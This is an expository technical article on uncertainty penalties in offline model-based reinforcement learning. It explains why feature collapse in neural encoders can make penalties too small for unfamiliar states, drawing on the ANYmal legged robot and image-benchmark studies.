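# Feature collapse and the low uncertainty penalties it gives to novel states

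## How uncertainty penalties keep a policy near its data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings and never acts while it learns. The recordings cover only part of what could happen, so an agent that optimizes freely tends to settle on behavior outside the recordings that looks good only because its predictions there are wrong.

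A common remedy is an uncertainty penalty, which discourages the agent from straying from its data by lowering the reward wherever its own predictions look unreliable. The penalty is only as good as the measure of unreliability it uses, and many such measures start from a neural network's compressed description of the situation. If the network gives an unfamiliar situation the same description as a familiar one, a failure known as feature collapse, the penalty for the unfamiliar situation is too small.

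### A robot with an hour of recordings

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) taught ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, to walk at commanded speeds using about an hour of its own logged movement and no physics simulator.

The state s is a list of 45 numbers: the velocity and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity relative to it, and the position, velocity and torque of each of twelve joints. The action a is a target position for each joint, which the controller sends fifty times a second. A policy π is the rule that picks the action, in this case a neural network. The reward r(s,a) is highest when the robot moves at the commanded speed, and is reduced when it knocks its knees, tilts or strains its motors. The log holds about 180,000 transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

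Li and colleagues use such a log to train a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the last 32 states and actions. They then train the policy inside this model. Thousands of imagined robots start from logged states and run for a hundred steps, with each prediction feeding into the next, while the learning algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that led to more reward.

The real-world log came from a competent controller that never let the robot fall over or hit anything, so the log has no examples of a robot tipping over. The model still returns a prediction for a tipping robot, but no recording has ever corrected it. The prediction's true error, the gap between what the model predicts for a state and action and what really happens, could be any size. If the model predicts that a robot leaning at forty degrees moves forward at exactly the commanded speed, a search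 for high reward is likely to find that prediction.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. For example, a model trained on enough recorded falls will learn to predict them. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the process, such as jitter in the joint sensors, and more recordings would not reduce it. A penalty meant to keep a policy near its data should track epistemic uncertainty.

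Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the distinction between noise and what a model could learn to predict is a modeling convention, and that the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and the features it works with. For example, a foot slipping on gravel is noise to a robot that records only its joints and balance, but with a camera the robot could have learned to predict the slip.

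### The penalized reward and what it guarantees

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, gave the penalty its standard form. (The name stands for model-based offline policy optimization.) They replace the reward r(s,a) with

r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

and then train the policy inside the learned model as before. Here u(s,a) estimates how wrong the model is at that state and action, and the weight λ sets how much reward a unit of doubt costs. A robot that leans into an unrecorded posture may still collect a high predicted reward there, but it pays λu for every step it stays. The penalty does not forbid such excursions. MOReL, a method from the same year, ends an imagined run once uncertainty crosses a threshold, whereas Yu and colleagues wanted a policy to be able to take a few risky steps and come back.

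Their justification is short enough to follow in full. Write J(π) for the return of a policy in the real world: its expected total reward, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some γ a little under 1. Write Ĵ(π) for its return inside the learned model. Yu and colleagues show that the gap between the two is a sum over the states and actions the policy visits inside the model. Each term is the value gained or lost because the model's next state differs from the real one. If no single reward exceeds r_max in size, no state can be worth more than r_max/(1 − γ). So each term is at most γ · r_max/(1 − γ) times the distance between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true probabilities. (The distance here is total variation, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Noise that the model describes correctly adds nothing to it.)

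Now the premise. Suppose that u(s,a) is at least as large as this distance for every state and every action. Yu and colleagues call such a u an admissible error estimator. Set λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ), and let E(π) be the policy's expected penalty, the discounted sum of u along the paths it takes inside the model. Then Ĵ(π) and J(π) differ by at most λE(π), in either direction. It follows that the penalized return, Ĵ(π) − λE(π), never overstates the real one. It also never falls below J(π) − 2λE(π), because the model can understate the return by λE(π) and the penalty then takes off the same amount again. The learned policy π̂ is the one with the highest penalized return, so for any comparison policy π:

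J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − λE(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − λE(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λE(π)

The learned policy π̂ has a real return at least as high as any other policy's, minus 2λ times that other policy's expected penalty. The policy that collected the data should have a small expected penalty, because the model was trained on the states it visited, so π̂ should perform about as well as that policy or better. The guarantee is much weaker relative to an excellent policy that visits states far from the data, because that policy's expected penalty is large.

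However, the premise is hard to satisfy because the inequality has to hold everywhere the optimized policy goes inside the model, and nobody knows where that is until the optimization has run. The theory also requires a large penalty weight λ, which is 99 when rewards are at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99.

Yu and colleagues do not claim that their practical version meets these terms. They train several networks, each of which predicts an average next state and a spread around it, and use the largest predicted spread as u. They write that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and λ must be tuned by hand, with higher values where u understates the error. It is also unclear whether the estimator measures epistemic uncertainty. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classifies it as aleatoric, because each network learns its spread as a description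 of noise.

The uncertainty penalty still helps. In 11 of 12 settings of D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, the penalized method had a higher average score than MBPO, the unpenalized algorithm it builds on. The difference was clearest on a task where a simulated ant had to run at an angle to the direction it had run in the data. The average return was about 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it.

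On ANYmal, the choice of λ determined whether the robot walked. Li and colleagues trained policies at several values. At 0.5 and below, the policies earned high rewards inside the model but failed on the real dynamics, with collisions and robots that could not keep up a gait. At 2.0 and above, the robot mostly stood in place. A value of 1.0 produced steady walking. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) reports a similar effect in simulation, where a larger λ narrows the gap between the reward a policy earns in the model and the reward it earns in the simulator. So the penalty helps even when nobody can show that u is admissible, but finding the right λ requires some way of checking the policy outside the model.

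### Reading uncertainty from features

One natural way to compute u is from an input's distance to the recorded data, but measuring that distance between raw inputs works badly when they are large and structured. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) notes that distance between raw images means little. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes nearly every number in it without changing anything of interest.

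The usual way to avoid this problem is to measure distance between the outputs of an encoder. The encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an input x (a state, or a state with an action) into a vector of features f(x). In an image classifier, it is typically everything up to the last layer. In ANYmal's dynamics model, it is a recurrent network that turns 32 steps of history, with 57 numbers per step, into a vector of 256 numbers. These vectors lie in the feature space, which training shapes to suit the prediction task. There are three common ways to compute an uncertainty from this space.

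Van Amersfoort and colleagues put a Gaussian process on top of the features. A Gaussian process is a regression method that returns a variance along with each prediction, and the variance depends on how similar the new input is to the training inputs. A function called the kernel supplies the similarity. Here it compares features, and a common choice is k(x,x′) = exp(−‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale. The uncertainty is then

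u(x) = k(x,x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x

where k_x lists the similarity of x to each training point, K holds the similarities of the training points to one another, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the noise variance. The formula is easier to grasp with a single noiseless training point. At feature distance d from it, the variance is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²): zero at the point itself, 0.63 at one length scale, and practically 1, the maximum, at three. With n training points the exact calculation takes time proportional to n³, so van Amersfoort and colleagues approximate it with a small set of representative points. Ten were enough for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs.

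A cruder reading needs no kernel. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every feature vector to length 1, so that z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and takes the distance to the k-th nearest training point:

u(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The nearest-neighbor distance makes no assumption about the shape of the data in feature space, but because the features are scaled, two inputs whose features differ only in length get the same score. The distance was originally compared with a threshold to flag unfamiliar images. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbor distance as a reward penalty, with a λ that rises from half its base value in dense regions toward twice that base value far from the data.

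The remaining option is to model the density of the training features and treat low density as high uncertainty. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) does this for classifiers by fitting one Gaussian to the features of each class c, with mean μ_c, covariance Σ_c and weight w_c:

u(x) = −log ∑_c w_c N(f(x); μ_c, Σ_c)

The classifier's output probabilities give the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. *probly* (2026) gives the same definition of the method's epistemic uncertainty. A dynamics model has no classes, so the simplest adaptation would be to fit a single Gaussian to the training features. Up to a constant, the score would then be half the squared distance from the average feature vector, scaled by how much the training features vary in each direction.

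The three scores are not interchangeable as penalties. A Gaussian-process variance is in the squared units of the quantity the process predicts. A neighbor distance is in feature units, and a negative log density has no natural zero and can be negative. These formulas don't guarantee that u is at least as large as the dynamics model's error, and multiplying by λ fixes this only if the score is roughly proportional to that error.

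### Ensembles, and what is in use now

Most offline reinforcement learning instead gets u from an ensemble of several networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The networks agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are missing, so the size of their disagreement serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If μ_i(s,a) is the next state that network i predicts, u may be the standard deviation of the μ_i, or the largest difference between any two of them. Gillis and Trappenberg describe independently trained ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning. An ensemble typically has five networks, which take five times as much compute as one.

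Practice in 2026 still follows the 2020 template. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats predicted reward minus λu as the common formulation. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) say in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* that existing model-based algorithms use the standard deviation of ensemble predictions for u, and *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest pairwise difference. Penalties computed from feature distance or density are less common. The computation needed for full ensembles is one reason to consider alternatives. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "computationally daunting" to train an ensemble of diffusion models, which build up each prediction by removing noise over many steps, and uses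 another measure instead.

The need to save computation also pushes ensembles toward relying on learned features. ANYmal's ensemble is one encoder with five small prediction heads on top. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) found that, in the released version, each member shares 89% of its parameters with all the others. The disagreement among the heads ranks the model's errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over a hundred steps, but it is too small. To cover the errors as often as a correctly sized spread would, it would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step and 31 times larger at a hundred. A larger λ could make up for a constant shortfall, but this one grows with the number of steps. Singh trained no policy, so the effect on the robot's behavior is unknown, and the measurements come from one robot and one gait. The architecture's limit is more general, because the heads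 "can disagree only about what that trunk carries", the trunk being the shared encoder.

If the encoder maps a recorded state x and an unrecorded state x′ to the same vector, then any penalty u computed from the features alone has u(x′) = u(x), which is small. This is true whether the penalty is a variance, a neighbor distance, a log density or the spread of five heads. A dynamics model that uses those features also predicts the same next state for both. For example, let x be ANYmal in mid-stride, and let x′ be the same stride with a jammed foot that drives one knee torque far above anything in the log. If the encoder drops the torque reading, the model predicts a normal step in both cases, and the penalty is equally low. The error at x′ is larger than u, so the estimator is not admissible and the guarantee does not cover a policy that goes there.

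## What feature collapse is and why training produces it

The jammed foot is an example of feature collapse, because the encoder gives an unrecorded state the features of a recorded one. More exactly, an encoder f collapses an input x when x is far from every training input but f(x) is almost identical to the features of at least one of them. Write x₁, …, x_n for the training inputs and d for a distance between inputs, and choose a large threshold Δ and a small threshold ε. Then f collapses x if

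d(x, x_i) ≥ Δ for every i, and ‖f(x) − f(x_j)‖ ≤ ε for some j

The first condition must hold for every training input, since an input close to any one of them is familiar. The threshold ε should be small compared with the feature distance over which the penalty rises. For a Gaussian process with one noiseless training point, a feature distance of a tenth of a length scale gives an uncertainty of 0.01 out of a maximum of 1, so a policy that visits such an input receives almost no penalty.

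The definition doesn't specify how to measure the distance d. For ANYmal's 45 numbers, an ordinary distance works reasonably well once each quantity is on a comparable scale, but it means little for raw images. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) instead assume a distance under which two inputs are apart only if they differ in meaning. This is closer to what a designer wants, but nobody can compute it directly.

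### Where the term comes from

The name "feature collapse" comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020). The paper's image classifier, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), learns a centroid, which is a point in feature space, for each class. It measures uncertainty as the distance from an image's features to the nearest centroid. Training moves each image's features toward the centroid of its own class and away from the others. The loss has no term for inputs unlike the training data, so the encoder may put those on a centroid as well.

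DUQ showed feature collapse on two moons, a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. Without extra regularization, it was certain about regions that extended well beyond the crescents. To fix this, DUQ adds a gradient penalty, an extra loss term that pushes the slope of the classifier's output toward 1, so that the output is neither too steep nor too flat. The November 2026 tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* still uses "feature collapse" in this sense and traces the risk to training the distance layer and the features together.

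A 2021 figure by van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrates feature collapse. They trained a network to separate two blobs of points in the plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through its encoder, marking one with a star. The encoder squeezed the whole plane onto a single line, and the star, which had been away from both blobs, landed on top of points from the blobs. A second network kept the points' relative positions. It used residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, and spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input.

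To tell two blobs apart, a network only has to compute how far a point lies along the line through them. It can ignore the point's distance from that line, even though points far from the line are the kind of input that an uncertainty penalty should catch.

### What a task loss throws away

The 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues contains an even smaller example. Each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped by noise. The best possible classifier is sign(x₁), so an encoder that keeps x₁ and drops x₂ loses no accuracy. The input (1, 1000) lies a thousand standard deviations from the training data, but this encoder gives it the same features as (1, 0), so any penalty computed from those features is as low as for an ordinary input.

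This example proves only that the loss permits collapse. It doesn't show why training would produce the encoder that drops x₂ rather than one that keeps both numbers, which is just as accurate.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove such a preference for an idealized loss. They suppose that training minimizes

I(x; z) − βI(z; y)

where z stands for the features, y for the label, and I for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term charges the encoder for everything it retains about the input, and the second rewards it for what it retains about the label. Next, they split the input into two independent parts: class features, which determine the label in the training data, and domain features, which identify the kind of data, such as X-rays. If all the training data come from one domain, domain features don't help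 to predict the label. Keeping any information about them raises the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the best encoder keeps none.

Real training doesn't minimize this loss exactly, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur. Their experiments help show how close networks come. They measured nearest-neighbor distances in the features of DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a wide variety of images, before and after fine-tuning it on narrow datasets, such as colon tissue or satellite photographs. They scored the distances by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

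On average over ten datasets, fine-tuning lowered the score for flagging images from other domains, such as handwritten digits, from 0.996 to 0.910. It raised the score for flagging unseen classes from the same domain from 0.651 to 0.758. So training on narrow data made the features worse at recognizing images from other domains. But 0.910 is still far above the chance score of 0.5, so the fine-tuned features still carried a good deal of information about the domain. The networks moved toward the limit the theorem describes but did not reach it.

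The size of the initial weights also affects whether features collapse. *When Representations Align* (2024) describes a network trained to output either the horizontal or the vertical position of a blob in an image, depending on a context signal. When the initial weights were small, the features collapsed along whichever position the context made irrelevant, but when they were large, the features still varied with that position after training. The task was the same in both cases, so the loss alone does not determine whether an encoder collapses.

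Training probably pushes a dynamics model to keep more information than a classifier, because the model has to predict 45 numbers rather than pick one of ten labels. It can still discard whatever was redundant in the log it was trained on. During an hour of trouble-free walking, the joint positions and commands may predict a knee's torque so well that the encoder can ignore the torque reading without making its predictions worse. When the foot jams, the positions and commands no longer predict the torque, so ignoring the reading loses information.

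Held-out data from the same log won't reveal feature collapse. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), Franchi, Yu and colleagues trained two small networks on the two-moons data. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but the features of the two classes, projected onto a plane, overlapped heavily in one network and were well spread out in the other. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that test log-likelihood, a standard score for probabilistic predictions, also misses collapse, because it measures uncertainty only on inputs like the training data and collapse affects other inputs.

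### The log-determinant in deep kernel learning

Some losses actively reward an encoder for drawing features together. Deep kernel learning is the combination of an encoder with a Gaussian process on its features, usually with both trained at once. Training maximizes the log marginal likelihood, which is the log of the probability that the model gives to the training targets y:

log p(y) = −½ log|K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + constant

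K holds the similarities between the training points, σ² is the noise variance, and the vertical bars denote the determinant. The term with y measures how well the model fits the targets. The log-determinant term is a complexity penalty, which is supposed to prevent overfitting by favoring simple functions. It has a minus sign, so training pushes log|K + σ²I| down.

Two training points are enough to show the effect. Let their features be a distance δ apart, with kernel k = exp(−δ²/2) and σ² = 0.01. Then K + σ²I is a 2 × 2 matrix with 1.01 on the diagonal and k elsewhere, and its determinant is 1.01² − exp(−δ²). The table gives the logarithm of the determinant at three feature distances, along with the whole loss (−log p(y) without the constant) for two points with the same target and for two with opposite targets.

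| Feature distance | log\|K + σ²I\| | Loss, targets 1 and 1 | Loss, targets 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.87 | 1.14 |
| 1 | −0.43 | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| 0.1 | −3.5 | −1.25 | 65.0 |

The log-determinant falls from about 0.002 to about −3.5 as the features draw together. If the two points have equal targets, the loss falls too, so training pushes the points together. When the targets are opposite, the poor fit adds far more to the loss than the lower log-determinant removes. With the noise variance σ² fixed at 0.01, the log-determinant cannot go below −3.9. But σ² is usually learned too, and as it approaches zero, the log-determinant of two merged points goes to minus infinity.

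Researchers disagree about how strong this pull is when there are many points. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argue that it dominates. Their argument uses the fact that nearly all such models learn an overall scale s for the kernel. Factor it out, so that K + σ²I = s(K̂ + σ̂²I), and write Q for yᵀ(K̂ + σ̂²I)⁻¹y. With N training points, the log marginal likelihood becomes, up to a constant,

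−(N/2) log s − ½ log|K̂ + σ̂²I| − Q/(2s)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = Q/N, which makes the data-fit term exactly −N/2, whatever the encoder does. Ober and colleagues conclude that any further improvement has to come from the complexity terms, mainly by making all the training points similar under the kernel, including largely unrelated ones.

Their experiment on a toy curve with 200 points is consistent with this account. The data-fit term settled near −100, as the formula predicts, and the trained kernel gave points across the whole range almost perfect correlation. The fitted curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly. An ordinary Gaussian process, without an encoder, fitted a smooth curve to the same points.

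Four years later, the inventors of deep kernel learning replied. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that s is not a free constant. At the optimum it equals Q/N, and Q depends on the encoder. Substituting it back gives a loss of

(N/2) log(Q/N) + ½ log|K̂ + σ̂²I|

The first term is large when the fit is poor, so a trade-off between fit and complexity remains. They add that the original argument would apply to almost any kernel. An ordinary Gaussian process could also shrink its determinant by choosing a very large length scale, which would make its fits almost straight lines, but this doesn't happen in practice.

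The two-point case suggests that both sides are partly right. With s at its optimum and σ̂² fixed at 0.01, moving the points from a distance of 2 to a distance of 0.1 lowers the loss from −0.13 to −2.45 if the targets are equal, and raises it from 0.13 to 2.45 if they are opposite. The remaining data-fit term therefore keeps points with different targets apart, as Wilson and colleagues maintain, but nothing in the loss does this for points with the same target. With many points, an encoder can also place the inputs along a short line in the order of their targets. Neighbors on that line are nearly identical, so the determinant is tiny, but a smooth function can still fit the targets.

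How much of this happens depends on the details of training. Ober and colleagues trained a deep kernel model to estimate people's ages from photographs, starting from a pretrained network. When they doubled the batch size, the number of images used for each update, from 100 to 200, the training objective improved from 1.03 to 1.43 and the typical error on test images fell slightly. But the test log-likelihood dropped from −4.74 to −10.43, which means the model became much more overconfident when it was wrong. They attribute the better result at the smaller batch size to the noise in small-batch updates, which keeps training from over-optimizing the objective. The experiment used ordinary test photographs, so it is only indirect evidence of overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.

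The derivation also has a gap. Van Amersfoort and colleagues write that the objective pushes far-away inputs onto the features of training points, but their proof covers only the training points, because K contains no others. It shows that the marginal likelihood can grow without bound if the encoder can bring training points arbitrarily close together and the noise variance can shrink to zero. Unfamiliar inputs are affected only because they pass through the same encoder. If the encoder has squeezed the training data onto a thin line, it hardly responds to some directions in the input, so an unfamiliar input that differs from the training data only in those directions also lands on the line. This happened to the star in the two-blob figure, although the loss did not specifically push it there.

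If the objective is part of the cause, changing it should reduce collapse. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) scores the model on new points, given some it has already seen, so overconfidence on the new points directly worsens its score. The paper hypothesizes that this may have discouraged collapse.

### How well the image benchmarks isolate the cause

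In a 2021 study of feature collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained deep kernel models on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the models' uncertainty could be used to distinguish its images from those of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used two existing methods, SV-DKL and GPDNN, each with and without a constraint on the encoder. SV-DKL scored an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint, no better than guessing, and 0.959 with it. GPDNN scored 0.876 without it and 0.958 with it. All four models classified CIFAR-10 well, with accuracies between 93.6% and 95.7%.

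However, the encoders differed in more than the constraint. The unconstrained models used VGG-19, an older network without residual connections. The constrained ones used a Wide ResNet, a newer network with residual connections, together with spectral normalization. The comparison doesn't include a Wide ResNet with a Gaussian process and no spectral normalization, which would show what the constraint adds. The closest model in the same paper is an unconstrained Wide ResNet with a standard classification output instead of a Gaussian process. Although the match is imperfect, its score of 0.932 suggests that the choice of network could account for much of the improvement. The constraint also can't explain why SV-DKL did so much worse than GPDNN, since both used an unconstrained VGG-19.

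*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* looks at the features more directly, comparing feature densities for handwritten digits, the familiar data, with those for pictures of clothing. In two older networks, LeNet and VGG-16, the densities overlapped, so the clothing looked as familiar as the digits. In a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization, they did not overlap. This comparison is similarly limited because the architecture and the constraint changed together.

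The DUQ experiments from 2020 are better controlled. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 with and without the gradient penalty, and the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN was 0.927 with the penalty and 0.861 without. They suspect that images within a CIFAR-10 class vary so much that training strongly rewards mapping very different inputs to the same centroid. A standard classifier with the same architecture but no centroids scored 0.906 without any penalty, which is consistent with this explanation.

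The benefit was much smaller on an easier pair of datasets. With clothing as the familiar data and digits as the unfamiliar, DUQ scored 0.948 without the penalty, 0.955 with the best penalty weight, and 0.934 with the largest. "Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network" also acknowledges that it can't fully explain why the penalty works, because the penalty leaves the encoder free to ignore changes in many directions. The controlled evidence therefore supports a moderate effect that depends on the dataset, but not the claim that an unconstrained encoder generally reduces a detector to guessing.

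### Problems that look like feature collapse

A network should often merge inputs. *Feature Collapse* (2023) uses the term for something helpful. In its language task, distinct words that play the same role get identical features, so the network generalizes well. When some of these words are much more frequent than others, a network without normalization gives the frequent words larger features, fails to merge them with the rarer ones, and generalizes worse. Image classifiers likewise rely on treating a cat on the left of a photograph like a cat on the right. A dynamics model can safely merge two inputs if the same thing happens next in both cases. For example, if ANYmal's state included a compass heading, the encoder could drop it on level ground.

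Neural collapse is easy to confuse with feature collapse because the names are similar and both involve features bunching together. It occurs late in the training of classifiers, after the training error has stopped falling. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes how the features of each class converge to their average, while the class averages move as far apart as they can. This describes only the training data, and an unfamiliar input may land on one of the clusters or in the empty space between them, where it would be easy to detect.

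The evidence on whether neural collapse makes it harder to detect unfamiliar images is mixed. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) added a loss term that pulls each class's features toward their center. The term improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.9483 to 0.9366. This drop is small and was measured with one architecture on one training set. Ray also cites earlier work in which scaling features to a fixed length brought on neural collapse sooner and improved detection.

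Feature collapse and neural collapse share a cause, since in both the network discards differences that the labels don't require. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of ten classes grouped into two sets of five, with a network trained only to tell the two sets apart. If the network also maps every new image from the same source to one of two points, no classifier that uses those features can identify the original ten classes with more than 20% accuracy. Jimenez and Katzfuss treat the two phenomena as distinct but use neural collapse as a warning sign. They avoid any layer where the variation within classes has dropped below a fifth of the total variation, arguing that an earlier layer may still have the distinctions that the last one has lost.

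A similar effect can occur in reinforcement learning. Many agents learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a state and action, by training each estimate to agree with the estimate for the next step. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found in *DR3* that this training can make the features of consecutive state-action pairs increasingly similar, as measured by their dot product. They link this to a loss of feature rank, in which the features occupy fewer and fewer dimensions. On two Atari games, the dot products kept rising even after the average value estimates had settled.

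The rise did not occur in the same kind of network trained by ordinary supervised regression, or when the next-step estimates used only actions from the recordings. Dynamics models such as ANYmal's learn by supervised regression, so this mechanism shouldn't affect them. It would matter for a penalty computed from the features of a value network. Even there, a large dot product does not prove collapse, because long feature vectors can have a large dot product without being close together.

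Missing sensor information is different again, because when two situations produce identical readings, the encoder has no difference to preserve.

A penalty can also be too low even when the encoder keeps every input apart. This can happen with random-feature approximations, which reduce the computation a Gaussian process needs by replacing its kernel with a fixed number of random functions of the input. This gives a linear model with a finite number of weights. With enough data, the uncertainty in all the weights shrinks to almost nothing, and so does the uncertainty in the model's predictions everywhere.

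A model with a single weight, y = wx, can have low uncertainty far from its training data. Let the prior variance of w and the noise variance both be 1, and let all n training points lie at x = 1 or x = −1. The variance of the prediction at x = 3, where there are no data, is 9/(n + 1). That is about 0.009 with 1,000 points and 0.000009 with 1,000,000. The extra points reduce the variance at x = 3 only because the model assumes that the function is a straight line. An exact Gaussian process with a short length scale would remain uncertain there, however many points lay at x = 1 and x = −1.

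Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrate this with SNGP, a method that combines spectral normalization with random features. They trained it on a curve with a gap in the data between −3 and 3. Its uncertainty in the gap was large with 1,000 training points, but with 1,000,000 it was indistinguishable from its uncertainty where there were data. Their own method, which summarizes the data with a few representative points, was about equally uncertain in the gap with both amounts of data.

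A designer can tell this failure from collapse by checking distances in feature space. If an unfamiliar input is far from all the training features but still has a low variance, the approximation is at fault, and constraining the encoder won't fix it. ANYmal's log, with about 180,000 transitions, could be large enough to cause the problem if there were few random features.

### A changed background

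The definition is hardest to apply when an input changes in a way that may or may not matter. For example, suppose a robot steers by camera and every recording shows a dry, grey floor. The floor's appearance isn't useful for steering, so the encoder discards it. If the robot later meets a green floor or a wet one, many pixels change while the features stay the same. If d is the distance between pixels, the encoder has collapsed both inputs.

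On the green floor, the robot's feet grip as they always have, so the model's predictions are right and a low penalty is correct. On the wet floor, the low penalty is a mistake because the model predicts a grip that isn't there. A distance based on meaning, like the one that Jimenez and Katzfuss assume, would count only the wet floor as a case of collapse. But choosing that distance requires already knowing that water affects grip and paint doesn't. Nobody can learn this from the recordings, because they include neither a wet floor nor a green one.

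Van Amersfoort and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in their example with x₁ and x₂, where the training data are identical whatever x₂ represents. If x₂ is a medical measurement, a value of 1,000 is alarming and the model should detect it, but if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the model is right to ignore it.

Once d is fixed, we can tell whether an encoder has collapsed an input by measuring distances. Whether the collapse does harm depends on the true error at that input, which we can learn only from new data or outside knowledge. Making the encoder sensitive to every change avoids having to decide which collapses are harmful, but it has drawbacks. The gradient penalty lowered DUQ's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%, and a robot with such an encoder would receive an uncertainty penalty for walking on the green floor as well as the wet one.

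## When a policy will exploit collapsed features

A collapsed input does no harm until a policy goes there. Training against a penalized reward will lead the policy there, and to a worse result than the agent expects, if five things are true:

1. The encoder gives a novel input the same features as a familiar one, or nearly the same.
2. The penalty depends on the input only through those features.
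3. The difference between the two inputs matters, so what really happens at the novel input is far from what the model predicts.
4. The policy can reach the novel input.
5. The predicted score there is at least as good as at the alternatives.

An input here is a state-action pair, and its score is the predicted return minus the uncertainty penalty. Training pushes the policy toward the novel input if it scores higher than the familiar one, and doesn't push the policy away if the scores are equal.

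### Does the encoder really lose the difference?

*ATLAS* (Fang, Yao and Cheng, 2026) measured how much information about novelty a planner's features lose. It studied LeWM, a model that learns from camera images and predicts features rather than pixels. The planner uses LeWM to predict the results of many action sequences, then picks the one whose final predicted features are closest to those of a goal image. The main test was PushT, where the planner must push a T-shaped block into position.

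Fang and colleagues ran the planner for 200 episodes and recorded how far each state lay from the training data. They then checked how well that distance, averaged over an episode's last three steps, separated failures from successes. The AUROC was 0.88 when distance was measured using the simulator's true positions and 0.76 with features from an intermediate stage of the encoder. With the final features, which the planner uses, it was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. On two other tasks, the AUROC with the final features was 0.55 and 0.49.

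LeWM's planner doesn't subtract a penalty, so the experiment shows only that a penalty based on distance in the final features would have predicted failure poorly. It is also unclear whether distance from the data leads to failure, since an episode may end far from the data because it has already gone wrong.

The best objection to the first premise is that the information often survives elsewhere in the network. Fang and colleagues raised the AUROC on PushT from 0.44 to 0.75 by adding a loss term that makes distances between training images in the final features match those in the intermediate ones. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that, in image recognition, small learned weights shrink features that would help to tell unknown classes from known ones, and that a detector improves if it uses the features from both before and after the shrinking.

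These repairs can only recover a difference that some layer still represents. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors relying on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose distinguishing features the pretrained encoder captures badly. The loss term in *ATLAS* compares training images only with one another. Fang and colleagues caution that a small training loss does not guarantee small errors on unseen states. A designer would still have to check whether the encoder preserves the particular difference that a policy might exploit. If the encoder shrinks that difference without erasing it, a larger λ may be enough.

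### Separate encoders can share a blind spot

The second premise looks false for an ensemble of fully separate networks. Each network has its own encoder, so one may keep a feature that another drops, and their predictions can then disagree. If each of five encoders had an independent 50% chance of dropping ANYmal's torque reading, all five would drop it only one time in 32.

However, the encoders don't make these choices independently. They learn from the same log with the same loss, and if the torque reading was redundant in the log, it was redundant for all of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what such shared errors do to an ensemble. Their subject is panels of language models that grade text, but the algebra applies to any set of predictors. If J members each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two members'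 errors is ρ, then

variance of the average prediction's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

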